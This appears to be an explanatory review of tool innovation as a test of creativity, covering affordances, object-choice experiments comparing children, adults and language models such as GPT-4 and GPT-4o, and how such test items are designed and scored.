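# Tool innovation as a test of machine creativity: can AI models put familiar objects to new causal uses?

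## What tool innovation is and how it differs from tool use

Tool innovation means reaching a goal by finding a new use for a familiar object or by making a new tool. Psychologists study it in children, and biologists in animals. More recently, researchers have used it to test whether AI models can do more than repeat uses that people have already described.

A person without a screwdriver can turn a slotted screw with a coin. If they learned the trick from a parent, this is tool use, which means using an object to reach a goal in a way the user already knows. If they have never come across the trick and work it out by looking at the slot and searching their pockets, it is tool innovation. The hand movement is the same in both cases, so an onlooker cannot tell them apart.

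Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, compare the problem to marking an exam, where a right answer may come from memory or from knowledge that would also let the student make new predictions. They add that a novice can get the result by copying how someone else uses a tool, without entirely understanding why the tool works.

But ordinary tool use involves more than memory. According to *The neural basis of human tool use*, using familiar tools may depend on two separate mechanisms: knowledge of what a tool is conventionally for, and the ability to infer its function from its structure. Some of the evidence comes from people with damage to the left side of the brain. *How Our Cognition Shapes and Is Shaped by Technology* describes patients who rub a nail with a hammer instead of striking it. Patients also have such difficulties when they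 must solve mechanical problems with tools that are new to them. Some researchers conclude that every use of a tool, familiar or new, involves the same reasoning about physical properties, which they call technical reasoning. If they are right, anyone who handles a screwdriver sensibly already has much of the ability needed for the coin problem. But a solver can complete a familiar task from memory alone, which is much harder without the screwdriver.

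### Affordances and causal properties

In his 1979 chapter *The Theory of Affordances*, the psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what the environment offers an animal. Here, an affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a given agent. The definition includes the agent because the same object can make an action possible for one agent and not for another. In one of Gibson's examples, a person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch cube. Similarly, the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse.

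A causal property is a feature of an object that makes an action work. The coin has several. It is thin enough to enter the slot but fits closely enough not to slip out. It is rigid, so when the fingers twist it, its edge presses against the slot's walls instead of bending. The part that sticks up gives the fingers some leverage. The coin's portrait, colour and value don't affect whether the action works.

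One way to test whether a feature is a causal property is to change it and try again. A chocolate coin the same size as a real one crumbles when used to turn a slotted screw, while the end of a steel ruler works even though it isn't money. If the screw has a hexagonal socket instead, the real coin can't turn it, although the coin itself hasn't changed. Causal properties therefore explain affordances, as long as they include the properties of the screw and the hand as well as those of the coin.

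An object's name is a poor guide to what it can be used for. Gibson pointed out that a stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and that people can see what it affords without classifying it. An object's material is no better a guide. *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge* gives the example of wood, which can be resilient, opaque or flammable depending on what someone wants from it, while glass, metal and plastic can all provide resilience too. In *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025), a saucepan stands in for a hammer because it is heavy, solid and flat. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) also considers the parts of an object. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp enough to pry or cut.

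Gjerde and colleagues argue that a solver has to break the usual tool down into abstract properties, work out which ones the job needs, and look for those in other objects. Gibson held instead that people normally see what an object affords without first noticing its separate qualities and adding them up. When Gjerde and colleagues asked 100 people how they had solved such problems, 65% reported picturing the solution, 23% reasoning about properties, and 12% relying on intuition. People can misjudge how they think, so these reports do not settle the question, but they are a reason not to treat a correct choice as proof that the solver reasoned from one property to the next.

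### Finding a new use and making a new tool

Rawlings and Legare (2021), in *Toddlers, Tools, and Tech*, define tool innovation as "designing new tools, or using old tools in novel ways", to solve new problems. The coin is an old object in a new role. For the making of tools, the most common test with children is the hook task. A child sees a small bucket with a reward at the bottom of a narrow tube, and has a straight pipe cleaner to hand. The solution is to bend one end into a hook and fish the bucket out. (The task came to child psychology from research on tool-making crows.)

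Making a tool counts as innovation only if the maker isn't copying. *Imitation by combination* uses "tool manufacture" when children reproduce a tool they have watched someone make, and "tool innovation" when they make the same tool unaided.

Making a tool differs from finding one, and a solver can manage one without the other. Rawlings and Legare report that children as young as four can pick a ready-made hook over a straight pipe cleaner, yet most children under eight or nine fail to make the hook themselves. Partly for this reason, Yiu and colleagues chose to study new uses of everyday objects. Researchers testing AI models have mostly followed them, asking which object would do a job when the usual tool is missing. A good score on these tests is evidence that a model can find new uses for objects, but not that it could design or make a hook.

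There is no sharp line between a known use and a new one. Yiu and colleagues mention someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf and infers that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. That person may never have seen the taller ladder used that way, but the step is small. Using a coin as a screwdriver is a larger step, because the solver has to set aside what coins are for. Psychologists call the difficulty of doing so functional fixedness.

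### New to whom?

People who say that a use is "new" may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

In the weakest sense of novelty, the use is new to the solver. A child who thinks of turning a screw with a coin, having never seen it done, has found something new in this sense even if every adult around them knows the trick. Rawlings and Legare cite the term P-creativity for an idea that is new only to the individual, and H-creativity for an idea that nobody has had before.

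A stronger claim is that the use is absent from the record of human uses: nobody has written it down, drawn it or filmed it. The coin fails at once. Fantastic Handyman's *What to Use if You Don’t Have a Screwdriver*, a post on a trade blog, includes the edge of a small coin among its household substitutes, and there are even screws with a slot made for a coin. (Absence from the record is still weaker than H-creativity, since people have plenty of ideas that leave no trace.)

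The strongest claim is that the use relies on a causal property that nobody knew about before. The first person to find north with a piece of magnetic stone relied on such a property. Turning a screw with a coin doesn't qualify, because everyone knows that coins are thin and rigid.

The only kind of novelty a test can establish is that a use is new to the solver, and even that takes some care. *Eureka!* (Carr, Kendal and Flynn, 2016) explains how to do this with children. The experimenter presents a task the child has not met before, so any behaviour the child has not seen someone else perform in full counts as new to that child. The paper advises against a stricter standard because almost every new behaviour contains old pieces.

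The same reasoning is harder to apply to an AI model. An experimenter can build an apparatus that no child has ever seen, but a model's training data may include much of what people have put on the internet, so the model may have been trained on any use described there. To show that a use is new to the model, a tester has to search that record for it. Finding nothing is good evidence but not proof, since no search covers everything that went into training. Writing new questions is of limited help because their answers may still be known uses. For example, an original story about a loose battery cover, a camping trip and a pocketful of change could still have the old coin trick as its answer.

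A test with a fixed reference answer cannot assess whether a model can discover unknown causal properties, because the test's makers must already know why an object works before they can mark it as correct.

### Why tool innovation counts as creativity

Psychologists' standard definition of creativity has two parts. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* calls them effectiveness and originality, and describes the definition as relatively consensual, though not free of ambiguity. Other writers use the words "useful" and "novel". In *Imitation versus Innovation*, the preprint of their article, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) add that the idea has to be useful within the constraints of a certain context.

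Tool innovation combines novelty and usefulness under a constraint. When someone without a screwdriver turns a screw with a coin, the missing screwdriver is the constraint, the coin's unfamiliar role is the novelty, and the turned screw is the usefulness. Both novelty and usefulness are necessary, so trying a sock would not qualify because it would not turn the screw, and neither would using a screwdriver, which is the usual tool.

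Tool innovation attracts researchers because one half of the definition, usefulness, can be checked physically. Anyone can test whether a coin turns a screw by putting it in the slot and twisting, whereas readers may never agree on whether a poem is good. The physical check doesn't show whether the use was new or how the solver found it. Carr and colleagues note that innovations can happen by accident, and that some animal researchers are wary of inferring causal understanding from a successful one. Tests of AI models often skip the physical check. Both Yiu and colleagues and Gjerde and colleagues scored a model's choice of object against an answer they had settled beforehand, so the score's accuracy depends on their judgement of what would work.

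Rawlings and Legare define creativity as generating new ideas but not implementing them, and they say an innovation should also spread to other people. By that standard, a model that answers "use a coin" has shown creativity at most. Researchers who test models generally require less and count a correct proposal as a success.

### Terms for the models

A language model is a computer program that developers first train to predict the next piece of text, using very large amounts of writing. It answers a question by generating text one piece at a time, each piece depending on what came before. Developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. A multimodal model also handles other kinds of data, typically images, so a tester can show it a photograph of a coin instead of writing the word. The prompt is whatever the tester gives the model to respond to: the question, the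 list of objects and any instructions.

At each step the model computes a score for every possible next piece of text and turns the scores into probabilities. Sampling temperature controls how much chance enters into the pick. If piece i has score z_i and the temperature is T, then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the possible pieces. Suppose that only "coin" and "ruler" are in play, and that at temperature 1 the model picks "coin" 80% of the time, which is odds of four to one. At temperature 2 the odds fall to two to one, and it picks "coin" about 67% of the time. The formula does not work at temperature 0, where by convention the program simply takes the piece with the highest score. Yiu and colleagues used temperature 0; Gjerde and colleagues compared 0, 1 and 2. Above 0, a single answer tells a tester rather little, because the same model may choose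 the ruler on the next run.

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Gjerde and colleagues did this by changing one line of the prompt. In the standard version, they told the model to name only the chosen object, and in the other they told it to "Evaluate the suitability of each object separately. Then, specify your choice." Many newer models produce such reasoning without being asked, so a tester who wants to compare answers with and without it has to check the model's settings as well as the prompt.

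Finally, AI developers use the phrase "tool use" to mean a model calling on other software, such as a search engine, a calculator or a web browser. Qian and colleagues treat that as a separate ability, part of what they call practical intelligence, on which models have advanced quickly. Heinke and Osiurak (2017), in *Looking for intoolligence*, had already warned that sharing the word "tool" is not enough reason to link distant fields of research. They had found that models of how people handle physical tools did little to explain how people work a touch screen. A model's score on booking flights through a web browser doesn't show whether it knows that a coin fits a screw, so that has to be tested separately.

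## Why a system that predicts familiar uses might fail at new ones

Yiu and colleagues expected language models to do well at tool use and worse at tool innovation because of how they are trained. Training repeatedly has the model predict the next piece of a text and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. The model's predictions come to reflect which words tend to appear together. Text about nails often mentions hammers, so the model gives "hammer" a high probability after "she banged in the nail with a".

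A test question about drawing a circle shows why a new use might be harder. The compass is missing, and the options are a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. The teapot is the suitable object, since a pencil can follow the edge of its base. But compasses and rulers are often mentioned together, as in text about geometry lessons, while teapots mostly appear in text about tea. Few people have had a reason to write about drawing circles with a teapot. If a model relies on which words go together, and its training data contains little or nothing about that use, it will choose the ruler because of its association with the compass.

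### Imitation and innovation

Yiu and colleagues describe this as a contrast between imitation and innovation, which they link to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Interpolation means working out a case that lies among known cases, and extrapolation means working out one that lies beyond them. Someone who measured a seedling on Monday and Wednesday can estimate its height on Tuesday by interpolation. Estimating its height in October is extrapolation, and the estimate could be badly wrong because the plant may have died by then.

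Yiu and colleagues allow that imitation in this sense can go beyond copying and produce something new, as when the editors of a Wikipedia entry together write a text that none of them could have written alone. What they call striking innovation requires the solver to infer something beyond what it has already learned, often starting from knowledge of causes. A person who knows that tracing an object leaves a line in the object's shape can apply this to a teapot without having seen anyone trace one.

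Passing beliefs on is a different task from finding out whether they are true, and children do both. They often copy every step of a task they watch an adult perform, including steps that plainly do nothing. Psychologists call this overimitation, and it helps to preserve complicated skills. Children also experiment and change their minds when something surprises them. A language model is trained to predict text, so it can predict correctly by repeating a common mistake. Yiu and colleagues argue that nothing in this training is designed to find out whether beliefs are true.

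They also use models to find out which human abilities people could acquire from culture alone. If a model trained only on text can do something, that suggests imitation is enough to learn it. If it can't, the ability may require contact with the world. But under this rule, no test result could show that a text-trained model innovates. If the model picks the teapot, the rule implies that choosing the teapot needed less innovation than psychologists had supposed.

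### Models as cultural technologies

Yiu and colleagues conclude that people should think of these models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what others have already worked out. In the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses a lot of information about who makes and wants a product, and a buyer can act on it without knowing the details. They argue that a large model similarly condenses a vast body of human writing and lets people reorganise it. The summary is useful but, like a compressed photograph, loses information.

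Farrell and colleagues argue that models tend to be most accurate in situations that are common in the training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones, because developers build them to reproduce the probabilities of text and images on average. This matters for tool innovation, which requires new uses for familiar objects. They also argue that more data and computing power won't turn such models into intelligent agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* builds on their article and argues that people who expect large models to grow into agents with their own motives misunderstand what kind of thing the models are.

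But in the same *Science* article, Farrell and colleagues suggest that large models could reveal patterns across human knowledge that no individual has noticed. The link between a teapot's base and a circle could be a small pattern of that kind, with one half in a shop's description of a teapot and the other in a children's craft book. Calling a model a cultural technology identifies where its information comes from but does not establish how much the model can do with it.

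### Recombining properties

In the opposing account, a model might find new uses because text records the properties of objects as well as their uses. If some passages describe the shape of teapots and others explain tracing, a model might combine the two even if nobody has written about them together. Gjerde and colleagues call this breaking down and recombining of concepts "compositional reasoning", a term they take from Brenden Lake and colleagues' 2017 article *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*.

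The clearest example is a question about carrying water without a glass, where the suitable object is a swimming cap. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rejected the cap in some answers because a cap is for keeping water out. GPT-4o, a later model, proposed turning the cap upside down to make a container. Both models' answers mentioned the relevant property, but GPT-3.5 rarely applied it to the new job. When the task was to sweep a floor without a broom, GPT-3.5 similarly dismissed a wig as a hair accessory, whereas GPT-4o compared its strands to bristles.

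Gjerde and colleagues propose that models recombine properties through a loose, approximate process rather than by strict rules, which other researchers have found them to be poor at. In support, they cite work in which researchers found parts of a model's network that correspond to particular concepts and changed the model's output by altering those parts. They also cite contrary evidence. One study found that models do arithmetic with a collection of rough shortcuts, and another found that a model could navigate a city very well without an accurate map of it. Nobody has yet shown which process produces the swimming cap answer.

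A weak point of the recombination account is that people don't bother to write down what everyone can see. Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, call this reporting bias. Their example is chipping ice off a windscreen with a golf club or a ham sandwich. Most people have tried neither, but anyone who has held both objects knows the golf club would work better. A model has to learn this from text whose writers had no reason to mention it.

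Whether a use counts as interpolation or extrapolation also depends on how it is described. Drawing a circle with a teapot may be new, but tracing a round object to get a circle is a common classroom activity. The answer is outside what people have written when described in terms of objects, but well inside it when described in terms of properties. Someone who says that a model "only interpolates" needs to specify which description they mean.

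### Early evidence

Psychologists debated this long before chatbots. In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) ask the reader to imagine arriving in a foreign country with only a dictionary in the local language. The traveller looks up a word on a sign and finds a definition made of other unknown words, and looking those up only leads to more. They argue that a system that knows words only through other words is in the same position, so it cannot, even in principle, capture the meaning of new situations.

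They compared people with Latent Semantic Analysis, a method that counts how often each word appears in each of tens of thousands of texts and condenses the counts into a few hundred numbers per word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers measures how closely related the words are, and a value near 0 means they are hardly related.

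Glenberg and Robertson wrote 18 short scenarios, each with three endings. In one scenario, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, and she fills an old sweater with leaves, water or clothes. Leaves would work but are an unusual choice, water wouldn't work, and clothes would work and are closely related to pillows. The average cosine with the key word was 0.06 for both the unusual objects that would work and the objects that wouldn't, and 0.25 for the closely related objects.

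Twenty-four students rated how sensible each ending was, from 1 to 7. Among those who gave these ratings before any others, the averages were 4.32 for the unusual but workable uses, 1.31 for the unworkable ones and 6.10 for the related ones. So people easily made a distinction that was not captured in the word statistics. They also preferred the familiar option when it was available, so a pull towards familiar objects may not be peculiar to machines.

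The experiment does not support the claim about what is possible in principle. Glenberg and Robertson deliberately chose endings that the method would score alike, so it was bound to fail on them. The ratings show that people use something besides this measure of association, but a better statistical method might still find in text what this one missed.

Later researchers looked for such a method. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, collected more than 200,000 annotations and concluded that the neural models of the time still learned only associations that someone had explicitly written down. Three years later, Jones and colleagues returned to Glenberg and Robertson's scenarios with three newer models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. Their main measure was surprisal, which is higher when a model gives a word a lower probability:

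surprisal = −log₂ p

A word's surprisal rises as its probability falls: a probability of 1/8 gives a surprisal of 3, and 1/64 gives 6. If a model's probabilities reflect what objects can do, an unworkable use should have higher surprisal than a workable one. In one scenario, Erik has been wading in a lake and dries his feet with his shirt or with his glasses. GPT-3 reliably gave unworkable objects like the glasses higher surprisal than workable ones like the shirt, but BERT and RoBERTa did not. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers, while the other two had 340 million each.

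GPT-3 also showed no reliable preference between the shirt and a towel, the familiar choice. A model that relied purely on association should have favoured the towel. But with only 18 scenarios, the test could easily have missed a modest preference.

Jones and colleagues then compared GPT-3's surprisal with ratings from 123 students. Surprisal explained 13% of the variation in the ratings, while the workability of the use explained 34%. They concluded that GPT-3 captured only about a third of workability's effect on people. They thought larger models might close the gap, but also that word statistics might have a limit that only bodily experience or some other missing ability could overcome. They noted that in 2012 Johns and Jones had reproduced the human pattern on the same scenarios by adding people's descriptions of how objects look and feel to the word statistics. This suggests that the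 older method lacked information about properties, as the recombination account would lead one to expect.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models are far more capable, so its result is weak evidence of what they can do. But it did refute the argument that training on text alone cannot produce any sensitivity to affordances. The models showed some, even for uses that were unlikely to appear in their training data.

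### An illustration with invented numbers

Association and causal fit may both influence the same choice. Suppose that a model gives each object a score,

score = a × association + b × causal fit

where association is how closely the object goes with the compass, causal fit is how well the object would draw a circle, and a and b are the weights that the model gives to each. All of the numbers here are invented, and nobody has shown that a real model computes such a sum. Let the ruler have an association of 0.8 and a causal fit of 0.1, and the teapot 0.1 and 0.9. Then

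ruler = 0.8a + 0.1b

teapot = 0.1a + 0.9b

The teapot scores higher than the ruler if 0.8b is greater than 0.7a, that is, if b/a exceeds 0.875. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the ruler scores higher, 0.85 to 0.55. With both weights at 1, the teapot scores higher, 1.0 to 0.9, even though association counts as much as causal fit. A model can therefore choose correctly without ignoring association.

The threshold also depends on the other options. If a test's author replaced the ruler with an object that had a weaker association with compasses (0.4) and the same poor causal fit, a model would choose the teapot whenever b/a exceeded 0.375. The model with b = 0.5 would then pass. A model could therefore pass one test and fail another test of the same ability because their authors chose different wrong answers.

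In these terms, Yiu and colleagues expect b to be small when the training data does not contain the use. Gjerde and colleagues think b has grown from one generation of models to the next.

### What each account predicts

The two accounts lead to different expectations about when models will fail.

| | If the model relies on association | If the model recombines properties |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Mostly the associated object, rarely the irrelevant one | Objects whose properties the model has wrong, especially properties that people seldom write about |
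| Rare uses | Accuracy falls as a use becomes rarer in text, even if text describes the object well | Accuracy depends mainly on how well text describes the object, whether or not anyone mentions the use |
| Written reasoning | Little gain, because the reasoning draws on the same associations | A clear gain, because the model sets out each object's properties before it chooses |

Wrong answers are harder to interpret than the table suggests. When Gjerde and colleagues asked for a way to cut a cucumber into cubes without a kitchen knife, most people chose the suitable object, a ruler, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o usually chose a peeler, an associated object. This suggests that the models chose by association. Yet both models' explanations were that a ruler isn't sharp enough, which is a mistake about a property. Rulers are too blunt to cut most things but can get through something as soft as a cucumber,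 and people may learn this mainly by handling them. A tester who records only the choice therefore cannot tell whether the error came from association or from a mistake about the ruler's properties. Even the explanation is weak evidence, since a model can write a plausible reason that played no part in its choice.

Testing the prediction about rare uses requires pairs of uses that work equally well physically but differ in how often people write about them. Rare uses often work less well, which is partly why they are rare. Without matched pairs, a low score on rare uses may only mean that they are worse solutions.

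The evidence on written reasoning leans towards recombination. In Gjerde and colleagues' first experiment, chain-of-thought prompting brought GPT-4o roughly level with people. The gains were generally smaller in their second experiment, where the standard prompt also allowed long answers, so some of the earlier benefit may have come from letting the model write more. The association account could also explain the benefit if written reasoning works by creating a helpful association. Once a model has written "the teapot has a round base", the word "round" may make the teapot a more likely answer to a question about circles.

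Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, offer some indirect support for the value of written steps. When they asked models for a series of fitness products, early ideas constrained later ones, a pattern they call fixation. Fixation eased when the models drafted short titles, revised them to be more different, and only then expanded them into full ideas. This procedure differs from judging objects one at a time, and repeating one's own ideas is not the same as functional fixedness. Still, the result shows that a model's first suggestions can understate the range of ideas it can produce.

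### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Yiu and colleagues' broader closing claim about language models, that "they are not innovators themselves", is now false as a general statement about AI models. In 2026, AI models solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In October, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The models can't have copied the proof from their training data, because nobody had found one before. That is a much stronger kind of novelty than any object-choice test requires.

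The proof may recombine techniques that mathematicians already had, but most human proofs do too. If recombination can answer a question that specialists had failed to answer, calling it interpolation gives no reason to expect a model to fail at finding a new use for a teapot.

The proof doesn't settle the physical case, however. Mathematicians write down the definitions and assumptions that a proof may use, so a model can find what it needs in text, but nobody has written down everything that matters about pushing a ruler through a cucumber. A computer can also check a proof. To check whether the ruler works, someone has to try it on a real cucumber or build a simulation that gets the softness right.

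Differences in training matter too. Yiu and colleagues described systems that learned mainly by predicting text and images, and they allowed that systems that learn by acting on the world might come closer to innovation. Developers now also train models by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, and such checks are much easier to write for mathematics than for kitchen tasks. Much of the models' success in mathematics may therefore come from practice they have not had with physical objects. That success is also compatible with a narrower version of the original hypothesis, that prediction alone is not enough for tool innovation.

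## Building a test in which people and models choose an object

Yiu and colleagues tested their prediction with an object-choice test. The solver reads about a goal, learns that the usual tool is missing, and picks one object from a short list. Young children and language models can both take it, and anyone can score it. Choosing the objects is hard. If the wrong answers are too silly, everyone passes. If one of them would also do the job, a solver can lose a point for a sound idea.

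### Writing an item

The test writer first picks a goal that people almost always reach with one particular tool, such as drawing a circle, which makes most people think of a compass straight away. Staying dry is a poor choice because an umbrella, a raincoat and a shop doorway all come to mind, so taking away the umbrella leaves the other two.

The next step is to list the causal properties that the job needs, before thinking of any objects. To draw a circle, the pencil has to stay at the same distance from a centre or follow an edge that is already round. An edge for tracing also has to be rigid and lie close to the paper. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *TAILOR*, make this list a formal part of every task. TAILOR is a benchmark for programs that generate images and videos, and its makers write each task as

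x = (g, r, A, U, I)

where g is the goal, r is the usual tool, A is the set of properties that the job requires, U contains unusual substitutes that have those properties, and I contains tools that lack at least one of them.

After listing the properties, the test writer looks for an object that has them but is kept in a different place from the usual tool. To replace the compass, Yiu and colleagues chose a teapot, which has a round, rigid base and belongs in the kitchen. A roll of sticky tape would also work, but it may be kept in the same drawer as the compass, so a solver could choose it by association alone.

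The associated object must be something that people often find with the usual tool but that can't do the job. The ruler clearly meets the first condition. It less clearly meets the second, because someone can hold one end down with a finger, put a pencil against the five-centimetre mark and swing the ruler round to draw a rough circle. A solver who chose the ruler with this in mind would not have made a mistake about physics. An ordinary rectangular eraser would have been safer. Li and colleagues have a method that helps with the second condition. They take the properties that a job requires, ask a language model for the opposites (blunt for sharp, short for long), and search a database for objects with those properties. They were not looking for associated objects, but a test writer could check everything in the pencil case the same way.

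The irrelevant object is meant to detect solvers who are guessing or haven't understood the question. For the compass item it is a stove, which people don't associate with a compass and couldn't use to draw a circle. The stove does go with the teapot, however. Similarly, in an item from the 2023 preprint by Yiu and colleagues, the goal is to hold a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve, the suitable object is a plant pot, and the irrelevant one is a succulent. Whether or not this was deliberate, it is useful because a solver who has only learned to avoid the missing tool's obvious partner still has to choose between two kitchen objects, or two gardening ones, and will be right only half the time.

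In *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado kept this design but added a second associated object. One of their items appears below with the two from Yiu and colleagues.

| Goal | Usual tool | Suitable object | Associated object | Irrelevant object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a circle | Compass | Teapot | Ruler | Stove |
| Hold a hot cup of coffee | Mug sleeve | Plant pot | Coffee lid | Succulent |
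| Keep warm | Jacket | Curtains | Boxer shorts, umbrella | Bowl |

Being "unable to do the job" is often a matter of degree. In the jacket item, for example, boxer shorts would keep a person slightly warm. Curtains are still the reference answer because they cover far more of the body, but the item relies on solvers looking for the best option rather than any option that helps, so its wording should make that clear.

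Researchers also differ on what makes an object "associated". Gjerde and colleagues used how often the object appears in the same contexts as the usual tool. *Discovering New Functions in Everyday Tools by Children, Adults and LLM's*, a conference abstract from Yiu's project, instead describes objects that are related to the usual tool by category and appearance. A coffee lid and a mug sleeve often appear together but look nothing alike. Shared contexts are the better criterion for testing whether models rely on which words go together, because a model could learn that relation from text. Children may be more likely than models to choose an object merely because it looks like the usual tool.

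### The matching question

Each item needs a control. Yiu and colleagues showed the same three objects again and asked which would "go best" with the usual tool. The reference answer for the compass is the ruler.

This matching question checks whether a solver associates rulers with compasses. If it doesn't, the ruler is only a weak distractor, and choosing the teapot is little evidence that the solver can resist a familiar association. The question also helps to explain failures. A model that answers "ruler" both times has understood the words and followed the format, but it chose the associated object when asked what would work. If its answers are random both times, it may not have understood the task.

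Both questions use the same objects, so a solver has to change its answer to get both right. Someone guessing from three objects will get both right only one time in nine. A tester can therefore learn more by counting the items on which a solver got both questions right than by comparing two separate averages. It is also wise to ask the two questions in separate sessions, or to vary which comes first, because someone who has just put the ruler with the compass may find it harder to think of the teapot.

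The matching question also has a weakness, because what goes best with a compass is a matter of opinion. A thoughtful person might pair it with the teapot, since both can produce circles. Adults in the study gave the reference answer 84.9% of the time, which is high but well short of full agreement. A model that scores 85% therefore matches objects about as conventionally as the adults did, and a score of 100% would not make it better at the task.

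### Order, wording and checks

Yiu and colleagues noticed that models could change their answers when the order of the options changed. Three objects can appear in six orders, so they gave each model every item six times, once in each order, and averaged the results. Four objects can appear in 24 orders and nine in 362,880, so testers with longer lists shuffle them at random instead.

The wording of the question also affects its difficulty. In the jacket item, Gjerde and colleagues told the solver that people normally use a jacket to keep warm and that no jacket was available. This makes the situation clear, but it also puts the word "jacket" just before a list that includes other clothing. Asking only for a way to keep warm, without mentioning a jacket, would probably make solvers less likely to choose the boxer shorts. Either version is defensible, but their scores are not comparable.

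Before using an item, the writer should try it on adults and drop it if they disagree about the answer. Testing the actual objects is better still. Language models can speed up the writing, as they did for TAILOR. Li and colleagues started with 18 common actions, had a model propose tasks and substitute tools, and asked people to remove or correct anything doubtful. After two rounds of checking, they had 80 tasks, each with one usual tool, two unusual substitutes and two tools that would fail. For an object-choice test, however, a list of substitutes drafted by a model will consist mostly of ideas that a model can have. A person trying to open a wine bottle in a real kitchen without a corkscrew may think of others.

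### Results for children, adults and five models

Yiu and colleagues gave their test to 42 children aged 3 to 7, with an average age of 5.7, and to 30 adults (40 in the conference abstract). The children watched animations of each problem. The researchers later found that children could also do the task from a text description alone.

The five models received the same text as the people. They were OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-003, an early version of Anthropic's Claude, and Google's FLAN-T5. The temperature was 0, so the averages reflect differences between items and option orders, with little or no effect from random sampling. On the innovation question, which asks what to use for the job, a model scored 1 for the suitable object and 0 for any other reply.

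| | Innovation question | Matching question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 95.7% | 84.9% | +10.8 |
| Children | 85.2% | 88.4% | −3.2 |
| GPT-4 | 75.9% | 83.3% | −7.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.9% | 73.1% | −14.2 |
| Claude | 58.2% | 69.9% | −11.7 |
| FLAN-T5 | 45.7% | 74.8% | −29.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 8.9% | 59.9% | −51.0 |

Adults did better on the innovation question than on the matching question, but every model did worse. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for tool innovation.

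They also wrote that the models were almost as good as people at the matching question. That is true of GPT-4, which scored within two points of the adults, but text-davinci-003 scored 25 points below the adults. The weaker models' low innovation scores may therefore partly reflect general difficulty with the questions, as well as any special difficulty with new uses. FLAN-T5 is the clearest case of special difficulty with new uses, because it scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the matching question but 13 points lower on the innovation question.

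### Why 8.9% is not guessing

A solver who picks at random from three objects gets about 33% of the items right. The model text-davinci-003 got 8.9%, with a standard error of 2.3 points, so bad luck cannot explain the shortfall.

Always picking the object in the same position cannot account for it either. Each object comes first in exactly two of the six orders, so a model that always picks the first object would pick the teapot in two runs out of six and again score 33%. The same is true for a model that always picks the second or the last.

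To score far below 33%, a model has to tell the suitable object apart from the others and then reject it. Something else in the list must be attracting it, and Yiu and colleagues report that the models chose the ruler. A little arithmetic gives an idea of how strong the attraction might have been. Suppose that the model picked the associated object outright in a share p of its answers and guessed among all three objects in the rest. Its expected score would be

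score = (1 − p) / 3

Setting the score to 0.089 gives p = 0.73, which means the model would have gone straight for the associated object nearly three times out of four. Nobody knows whether the model worked this way, but the illustration shows that a tester can learn more from a score below chance than from a score of exactly 33%, which could come from guessing, a fixed habit, or a mixture of good answers and attraction to the ruler.

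One other explanation remains open. A reply such as "none of these" also scored 0, and a model that often gave such replies would have a very low score without any attraction to rulers. Testers can settle the matter by publishing how often a model chose each type of object and how often it chose nothing on the list. (The section on ruling out other explanations covers how to correct scores for guessing.)

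### How far GPT-4 was behind

The result for GPT-4 is harder to interpret than the one for text-davinci-003. GPT-4 scored clearly below the adults, by almost 20 points, but only 9.3 points below the children. With standard errors of 4.3 points for the model and 3.2 for the children, that second gap could plausibly be due to chance, even though the article's title is about what children can do and models cannot.

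Gjerde and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was less than ten points behind the children, and they suggest that the scores might instead be a sign of significant progress. The children were 10.5 points behind the adults, a wider gap than the 9.3 points between GPT-4 and the children. Nobody concludes from the wider gap that children cannot innovate, so the narrower gap should not be enough to show that GPT-4 cannot innovate.

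This comparison is a good argument against any claim that GPT-4 completely lacked an ability that children have. It does not count against the weaker claim that models of the time did worse than people. It also does not show that GPT-4 and the children reached their answers in the same way, especially since young children may find these items easier for their own reasons, for example because they are less fixed on what objects are normally for.

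The history of the study also supports Gjerde and colleagues' reading. In their preprint of May 2023, Yiu and colleagues tested a model called Bloomz but not GPT-4, and described the models as much less capable than both adults and children. In the article published that October, they included GPT-4 and softened the wording to "less capable than humans". They were unsure why GPT-4 did better. It had been trained on images as well as text, and also on people's judgements of its answers, and the test could not separate the effects of the two.

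### Harder items for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new items to make it harder for models to rely on patterns in their training data. Each item had four options: the suitable object, an irrelevant one and two associated ones. Random guessing would therefore score 25% on average, and a model that always chose an associated object would score 0%.

The researchers recruited 100 adults in the UK, aged 19 to 81, through the online service Prolific. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran each model through the items 25 times at each of three temperatures, and 10 more times with chain-of-thought prompting at temperature 1. Before collecting any data, they registered their predictions that GPT-3.5 would differ from people and that GPT-4o would not.

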